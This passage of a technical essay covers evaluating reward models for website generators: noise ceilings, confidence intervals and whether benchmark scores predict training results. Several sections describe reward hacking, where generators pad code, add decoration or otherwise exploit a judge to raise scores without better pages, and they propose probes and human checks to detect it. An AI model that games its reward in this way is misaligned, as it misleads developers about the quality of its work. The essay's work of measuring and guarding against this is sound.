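| 62.4% (the designers in DesignPref) | 62.4% | 74.9% |
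| 70% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

DesignPref has 20 judgements per pair, so it can be used to check the formula. Always choosing the majority's favourite in each pair would match individual designers about 70% of the time, which is within the range.

The ceiling also changes how to read a score below it. Suppose a reward model scores 70% and two people agree on 80% of pairs. If people split 89 to 11 on every pair, the reward model picks the more popular page about 76% of the time. If people are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it picks the more popular page in about 83% of the pairs that have one.

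The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The two people judge independently and come from the same population as whoever supplied the label.
- Every judgement names a winner, so ties play no part.
- Each label is one person's choice. If the label is the majority of a panel of five, the ceiling rises from 89% to about 99% when every pair splits 89 to 11. It stays at 80% when the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs, because a larger panel can't settle those.
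- The reward model has no information about the person who chose the label. A user's prompt may reveal some of that user's taste, so a reward model that picks up on it could beat a ceiling calculated from strangers.

With ties as a third answer, the ceiling's lower limit is still a, the rate at which two independent annotators agree, and its upper limit becomes (1 + √(6a − 2))/3. If WebDevJudge's human score of 84.56% measures that rate, its ceiling is between 84.6% and 91.8%. A reward model that predicted the most common verdict for each pair could therefore match the labels more often than an individual expert does.

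ArenaWebdevPreferences has only one vote per pair, so its accuracy ceiling can't be calculated from the votes alone. The closest evidence is from WebDev Arena, where Li and colleagues' annotators agreed with the original users on 77.4% of pairs, excluding ties. If two users would agree about as often, the ceiling is between 77% and 87%, so a reward model at 70% still has room to improve. But this estimate comes from fewer than 100 pairs on an older platform. Collecting a second vote on 300 of the new pairs would measure agreement to within about 5 points, which seems well worth doing for a dataset of nearly 7,000 pairs.

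### Confidence intervals and small gains

A benchmark is a sample of all the pairs that the builder could have collected, so every score has a margin of error. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is ±3.5 points on WebDevJudge's 654 pairs and ±1.1 points on the 6,858 pairs of ArenaWebdevPreferences. GPT-4.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by a single pair on WebDevJudge, so their order isn't meaningful. The margins are larger within a category. GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% on games and apps and 66.7% on specialised web technologies, but with just over 200 pairs in each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

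The formula gives too small a margin when several pairs share a prompt, because a reward model that misjudges one page tends to get several of those pairs wrong. The builder can instead draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the pairs for each prompt drawn, calculate the accuracy, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

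Comparing two reward models by their separate margins wastes information when both judged the same pairs. Most pairs are right for both models or wrong for both, and these have no effect on the difference. The margin for the difference is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

Here d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of the models is right, and g is the difference in accuracy.

Chi and colleagues found that adding a recording to code and a screenshot raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1%, a gain of 1.5 points. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 6,858 pairs, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 1.6 points, and the gain could have been noise. If both versions judged the same pairs and exactly one was right on 20% of them, the margin would be 1.1 points, less than the gain. The team used a paired t-test, which follows the same principle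 and also works when a judge earns half a point for being right in only one order.

On 654 pairs, the margin of error would be 3.4 points even with a paired test, so WebDevJudge is too small to detect a gain of this size. A benchmark would need about 7,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, again assuming that exactly one version is right on 20% of the pairs.

Adding more pairs doesn't remove every source of error. Two training runs on the same data can produce reward models of different quality, so Chi and colleagues trained each version five times. Testing many versions also produces some false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons between equally accurate versions will appear significant.

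### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Some developers test a judge by checking whether it ranks generators in the same order as people. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, measured agreement on both rankings and single comparisons. Eight models generated pages for 671 web-development tasks, and two judges scored the pages from their code and screenshots. Each task had a checklist of about 26 items, and the judges gave each item 0 to 10 points.

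The table below gives two measures of how well the judges' rankings match the human one. Spearman's correlation is based on how far apart each model's two ranks are. Kendall's is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both are 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A "battle" is a comparison of two models' pages for one task.

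| Judge and instructions | Spearman | Kendall | Model pairs in the human order | Agreement on battles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 24 of 28 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 25 of 28 | 36.1% |

The judge that ranked the models better agreed with people less often on single battles. Its ranking advantage is tiny, however, since Kendall's correlation implies that it put only one more pair of models in the same order as people did. With only eight models, a rough 95% interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.905 runs from about 0.55 to 0.98.

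The 34.2% agreement on battles is hard to interpret because the published table doesn't specify how ties count. If people and the judge had both picked a winner in every battle, 34.2% would be well below the 50% expected from guessing, which would be strange for a judge that ranks the models so well. Ties probably explain much of the gap. For example, if people had called half of the battles ties and the judge had called none, 34.2% overall would mean that the judge picked the same winner as people in 68% of the remaining battles.

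The judge's own ties may also affect agreement. Strict instructions spread its scores further apart, which should produce fewer ties, and agreement rose by 1 to 2 points while the ranking stayed the same. Eight models and 671 tasks allow 18,788 battles, but the table counts 15,698. The missing battles could be ties or pages without human scores. Until the rule for ties is clear, these percentages shouldn't be compared with two-way accuracy on other benchmarks.

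Even without ties, a judge can rank generators well while being nearly useless on single pairs. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's on 60% of tasks, and a judge also chooses A's on 60%, but independently of people's choices. They both choose A on 36% of tasks and both choose B on 16%, so they agree on only 52%. Yet both rank A above B, and over 671 tasks, chance is very unlikely to reverse that order. The ranking becomes unreliable only when the models are close. If the judge's true rate of choosing A were 52%, it would rank B first about 15% of the time.

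*UI2Code^N* gives a less extreme example. On 80 difficult screenshots, the judge's comparisons ranked the models in the same order as people did, but its scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.65 with human ratings. Yang and colleagues consider this good enough to separate good outputs from bad ones, which may be true, but it is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

Rankings also shift when a judge runs again. *The Verification Horizon* describes another judge, which scores recordings of pages in use, and reports Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, for two models. When this judge scored the same recordings five times, each model's rating varied by 22 to 26 points. The two models were about 40 points apart, which means the higher-rated one would win 56% of the time. A single run can therefore separate these two fairly well, but a 10-point gap would be weak evidence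 that one model is better.

Measuring chance-corrected agreement separately for each pair of generators shows whether a reward model does more than recognise the stronger generator. In the example with models A and B, the reward model agrees with people on 52% of tasks, the same rate as chance, so its corrected value is zero. A reward model that always chose A would agree with people on 60% of tasks, but its corrected value would also be zero. Both reward models would give a developer the correct leaderboard, but neither could help to choose the best of eight pages from the same generator.

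## Checking that a good score predicts good training

A high benchmark score shows that a reward model agrees with people about the pages in the benchmark. A developer who uses the model to train a generator also needs it to agree with people about the new pages the generator will produce during training, including the strange ones. Testing this takes much more work than calculating accuracy, and few teams have done it for websites.

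### Why training finds errors that a benchmark misses

Suppose 1% of a generator's pages have a large animated background that people find annoying, and a reward model scores these pages far too high. If a builder draws pairs at random from that generator, about 2% of the pairs will include such a page. Even if the reward model gets all of these pairs wrong, it loses only about 2 points of accuracy.

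Best-of-N sampling makes the same error much more common. Among 16 pages for one prompt, the chance that at least one has an animated background is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, and the reward model will pick that page. With 64 pages, the chance is 47%.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because each round makes high-scoring pages more common in the next. Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. In theory, the best generator under that penalty is:

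$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π(y) is the probability of writing page y, r(y) is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the animated pages score 1 point more than all the others and β is 0.2, their odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and their share of the generator's output grows from 1% to 60%. Chi and colleagues trained their website generators without this penalty.

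Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of scores across one generator's outputs for the same prompt affects training too. If a reward model ranks eight pages correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the generator learns little unless the training method rescales the scores.

### RewardBench 2's tests of its own scores

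Malik and colleagues checked their text benchmark against both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, which covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. For each question, each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark score accounts for about three quarters of the variation. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation more likely. *RM-Bench* also found that reward models with higher scores picked better answers in mathematics and programming.

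Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The generator's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. A related model trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse generators, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the generator to about the related model's level, with no clear advantage for the higher-scoring ones.

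Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. They started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the generator came from the Tulu family. The two families share a base model and differ only in later training, yet the mismatch lowered results sharply. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe on a model from their own generator's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

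The other text benchmarks tested also predicted the PPO results poorly, and scores on each correlated at 0.89 or more with RewardBench 2 scores across the 17 reward models. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among the top reward models. Benchmarks seem able to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose among good ones for reinforcement learning.

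Nobody appears to have published a similar test with many reward models for websites. The evidence there comes from a handful of training runs.

### Longer code for a higher score

*The Verification Horizon* compares three judges as sources of reward in its front-end experiments. Two were static judges that never operated the page. For the third, which was interactive, a model planned a list of clicks and keystrokes, a browser carried them out, and a judge scored frames from the recording against a rubric. Generators trained with the static judges wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test prompts were higher.

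The Qwen team's explanation is that the interactive judge rewards what the page does, not what its code looks like. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also received the source code. Perhaps the recording gave it better evidence, so extra code raised its scores less. Testing the judge with and without the code would show which explanation is right.

The team also used the interactive judge to filter training data. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages for each prompt, the judge picked the best, and the model trained on the picks. Its score rose from 78 to 84 in an internal human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on an automated benchmark. The human result is encouraging because the judge had no part in it. But the team reports no comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pages, so some of the gain could come from the additional training alone.

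### When the less accurate reward model trained the better generator

Chi and colleagues trained two website generators from Qwen3.5-9B, one with a reward model that read only code and the other with a reward model that received only recordings of random clicking. Each run used about 14,000 prompts, none of them for games, and produced roughly 107,500 websites over 35 updates. Both runs penalized failed builds and overlong answers in the same way, so those penalties can't explain the differences between the two generators.

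On 600 test prompts, the generator trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the other, and its code failed to build 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the other. The 7.2-point difference in failures has a margin of error of about 4 points, which accounts only for the choice of prompts. The team trained each generator once, and a second run might come out differently.

The generator trained with recordings also gained 6.7 points in win rate over the original Qwen3.5-9B. If this means it won 56.7% of comparisons instead of 50%, the gain equals about 47 points on the usual leaderboard scale, close to the team's estimate of more than 50. However, the verdicts came from Arena's internal judge. Arena calibrated that judge to its own data, and the reward model learned from votes on the same platform, so both may overrate the same things.

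The win rate also counts only websites that built and rendered. Chi and colleagues argue that this understates the benefit, which is true if the trained generator's websites build more reliably than the original's. But the 7.2-point improvement is over the other trained generator, not the original.

On ArenaWebdevPreferences, the reward model that saw only the full code was right on 69.7% of pairs, while those that saw only random clicking were right on 67 to 68%. A developer who went by accuracy would have chosen the code-only reward model. The resulting generator would have written more code and failed more often than one trained with a random-clicking reward model, and its working websites would have been of about the same quality. The 2-point gap is small, and the benchmark includes games, which the training left out. Still, the developer couldn't have predicted the extra code from the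 benchmark score, because it doesn't measure how a reward model responds to length.

### When the reward also supplies the test

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, built a reward from three parts:

- A program checks the basic syntax of the HTML and returns 1 or −1.
- GPT-5 scores a full-page screenshot for how well it follows the instructions, how it looks and how it is organised.
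- An agent based on GPT-4o plans a few interactions, tries up to three, and gets a point for each one that works.

The weights are 0.1 for syntax, 0.8 for the screenshot and 0.1 for interaction. Assuming each part is scored on a common scale with a maximum of 1, a page with valid code and a perfect screenshot score gets 0.9 even if nothing on it works. A page with valid code, working buttons and a screenshot score of 0.7 gets 0.76. These weights therefore reward looks much more than function. The team limited the agent to three interactions because such agents still fail often.

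Training with this reward improved a 4-billion-parameter model on OpenDesign, the team's own benchmark. The model averaged 1.04 successful interactions per page, compared with 0.71 after training on a judge's scores for the code alone, and its screenshot score was 81.9 out of 100, compared with 79.0. But OpenDesign uses the same screenshot judge and the same agent as the reward, so it would show the same gain if the generator had learned to get higher scores from them without improving its pages.

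The human comparisons are better evidence. On 100 prompts, people preferred the trained model's pages more than 55% of the time against two larger open models, and close to 50% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both strong models in 2025. With 100 prompts, 55% is hard to distinguish from an even split. None of the comparisons was against the same model before reinforcement learning, so they measure the whole training process, including its 358,000 training examples, rather than the reward alone.

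Xiao and colleagues also compared a GPT judge with ten people on 200 pairs. People agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time. At that level of human agreement, the noise ceiling is at most 81.9% by the formula for three possible answers. The judge was therefore either almost perfect at predicting the typical verdict or measured against something less noisy than individual votes, such as a majority.

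Tsai and colleagues checked more directly whether training had made their evaluator less reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward that combined successful builds, screenshot scores and interaction tests. They then compared the testing agent's judgments with people's on results from this model and two others that hadn't trained on the agent's tests. The agent agreed with people on 85 of 100 results from the trained model, about the same as for the other two (86 and 82). If the trained model had learned to fool the agent, agreement should have been lower. Serious conflicts, where one side reported full completion and the other none, were slightly more common for the trained model, at 5 compared with 1 and 3, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

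The same team found that neither interaction tests nor screenshots were enough as the only reward. Rewarding only interaction tests tended to produce bare pages that worked, while rewarding only screenshots improved appearance without making the pages behave correctly. On general web pages, accuracy on the team's tests was 26.1% before reinforcement learning, 38.8% with the screenshot reward and 41.8% with both rewards combined. Without two changes to how the combined run sampled and filtered pages, its accuracy was only 32.1%. The training procedure can therefore matter more than the choice of reward, so a fair comparison of reward models has to keep the procedure fixed.

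### Probe pairs for length and decoration

A probe pair tests for one suspected bias. The builder takes a good page and adds something that shouldn't raise its score:

- unused CSS rules and long comments, which leave the page looking and working the same
- an animation that delays the text by a second
- glowing shapes or gradients behind a paragraph
- a section that repeats what the page already says

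The first addition should hardly change the score, and the other three should lower it or leave it unchanged. As with other edits, a few people should check the visible changes, in case they prefer the page with gradients. Decoration is worth testing separately because judges may be instructed to reward it. Xiao and colleagues, for example, had their screenshot judge look for modern features such as lighting, transparency and gradients.

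The builder also needs pages with useful additions of similar length, such as a working search box. Otherwise, a reward model that simply penalizes long code would pass every probe.

Counting how often the padded page wins will reveal a consistent bias. If padding wins on 65 of 100 pages, the result is unlikely to be chance. The size of the score change also matters. Suppose a reward model's scores for eight pages from one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and padding adds 0.25. Under the rescaling that Chi and colleagues used, padding alone then raises a page's score by half a standard deviation, and the generator will learn to pad. Adding 10%, 50% and then 200% more code shows whether the score keeps rising.

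Probe scores should stay separate from overall accuracy. Fifty probes among several thousand ordinary pairs would lower the total by about a point at most, even if a reward model failed all of them.

### A best-of-N test with fresh votes

Probes only cover biases that somebody has thought of. A best-of-N test can expose others, because the reward model itself chooses the pages that people examine:

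1. Collect 300 new prompts, and generate 17 pages for each with the generator that the developer plans to train.
2. Set one page aside at random.
3. Have the reward model pick the best of four remaining pages, and then the best of all 16.
4. Ask people to compare each pick with the page set aside, without telling them which is which.

A reward model that picks at random will win half of these comparisons. One that always agrees with the voters will win 80% when it picks from four and 94% when it picks from 16, if there are no ties. With 300 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

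The change from four pages to 16 is especially informative. The page picked from 16 will have a higher score on average, so it should also win more often. If it doesn't, the reward model's highest scores no longer identify better pages, and training will push the generator towards pages with those scores.

The votes have to come from people because a judge model may share the reward model's mistakes. The prompts should also be new. Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark's prompts against twenty common tests of language models and removed any that overlapped, since shared prompts could make a benchmark look more predictive than it is.

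A repair test puts more optimization pressure on a judge without any training. Chi and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Luna repair broken games and check its own work over five attempts. As judged by a stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, Luna fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could play the games and 55.4% when it could only read the code. Luna's assessment of its success rate was also closer to Sol's when it could play. A builder can make the same comparison using people instead of Sol. If a judge approves 90% of the repairs and people approve 60%, the generator has produced many pages that the judge overrates.

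### A small training run

Training is the only direct test, but it can take a lot of computation. Chi and colleagues ran the generator on 192 GPUs. Xiao and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on eight GPUs in about seven days, which more teams could manage.

A useful experiment is to train the same generator with at least two reward models that score differently on the benchmark, and once more with a reward for successful builds alone. Chi and colleagues included a builds-only run, which helps separate the effect of learned preferences from the effect of writing code that builds. The prompts, penalties and number of updates should be the same in every run. Two or three runs per reward model would show how much the results vary by chance.

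People should then compare pages from the different trained generators with each other and with pages from the original generator. A page that fails to build should count as a loss. Suppose two generators' working pages are equally good, but 88.5% of the first generator's pages build and only 81.3% of the second's do. If failures are independent and two failures count as a tie, the first wins 53.6% of comparisons. Leaving out failures would put both at 50%.

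Evaluators can see when training goes wrong by saving the generator at several points and comparing the reward model's score with the human win rate at each one. Training is working while both rise together. If the score keeps rising after the win rate has levelled off or fallen, the generator has started to exploit the reward model. Changes in the amount of code, the number of animations and the build failure rate are often early signs of what it is exploiting.

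### Which step to return to

The builder needs to change the benchmark when a reward model scores well on it but a generator trained with that model produces bad pages. If the reward model scored only 55% on pairs that differ in function and the generator then wrote broken pages, the low score correctly predicted the problem.

| Result despite a good benchmark score | Likely cause | Step to return to |
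| --- | --- | --- |
| People don't prefer the best-of-N picks | The pairs compare different generators, or are too easy | Make pairs from repeated samples of one generator |
| Padding raises the score | Length or decoration predicts the winner in the benchmark | Balance the pairs, and report probe results separately |
| The picks look good but don't work | The labels or the evidence rest on first impressions | Have annotators use the pages, and give reward models recordings |
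| Voters disagree about the picks as often as chance | The pages are equally good, or tastes differ | Collect more labels per pair, or choose a narrower group of users |
| The trained generator writes bare pages that pass every check | The definition of "better" gives looks too little weight | Change the gate or the weights |
| Best-of-N works, but training doesn't | The reward model doesn't suit the generator, or the generator exploits it | Check model family and prompts, then make pairs from the trained generator's pages |

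The repair in the last row is particularly valuable because it adds rare reward-model errors to the benchmark. Pages from late in a training run contain the features that the reward model overrates, so people compare them with earlier pages and label each pair. The new pairs will be hardest for the reward model used in that run, so a fair comparison needs pages from runs with several reward models.

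### Keeping the benchmark useful

Benchmark pairs become outdated as generators improve. A reward model can score well on a benchmark full of overlapping text and missing buttons but fail to rank pages from newer generators that no longer make those mistakes. Builders can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for pages from older and newer generators.

Chi and colleagues split their data by time, so the 20,160 pairs that trained their main reward model are all older than the test pairs from July 2026. This matches real use, where a reward model has to judge pages from generators that didn't exist when people labelled its training data. A random split would put pages from the same generators in both the training and test sets and probably give a higher score.

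To measure how much accuracy is lost to age, a builder using a time split needs a test set from the earlier period as well as the later one. With about 4,500 earlier pairs and 6,858 later ones, the difference in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points at 70% accuracy, so the builder could detect a fall of 2 points. Removing prompts that appear in both periods matters because arena users often click the same sample prompts.

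Once pairs are public, they can end up in training data, and developers can tune their reward models to them even without copying them. In text, Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves, which suggests that some developers may have optimised for the old version.

A private holdout is a set of pairs that the builder never releases. Suppose a reward model scores 78% on 5,000 public pairs and 71% on 1,000 private ones. The 7-point gap is more than twice the margin of error, so the public score is probably inflated. This comparison works only if the builder chooses the private pairs at random. The 468 pairs that Chi and colleagues left unpublished wouldn't work, because filtering rules selected them and they include too many brand sites.

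To protect a holdout, the builder should run the reward models instead of sending out the pairs, and should limit how often each developer can submit. A developer who submits a hundred versions and keeps the best will gradually fit the private pairs too.

Tastes may also change. A colour scheme that looks fresh this year may look stale once every generator uses it, though the research on these benchmarks hasn't measured how fast this happens. A builder can have a similar panel relabel the same 200 pairs each year. If two panels from the same year choose the same winner on 85% of pairs, and panels a year apart do so on only 75%, tastes have probably shifted. The same-year comparison is needed because panels disagree somewhat even when tastes haven't changed.

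When the builder replaces pairs, the new set should be labeled with its date, such as "October 2026", and the old one should stay available. If the pairs changed but the name didn't, this month's score of 72% couldn't be compared with last month's score. Running several reward models on both versions shows how much harder the new one is. If all of them lose about 6 points, the new pairs are more difficult, but if one loses 15 while the others lose about 6, its developer may have fitted it to the old pairs.
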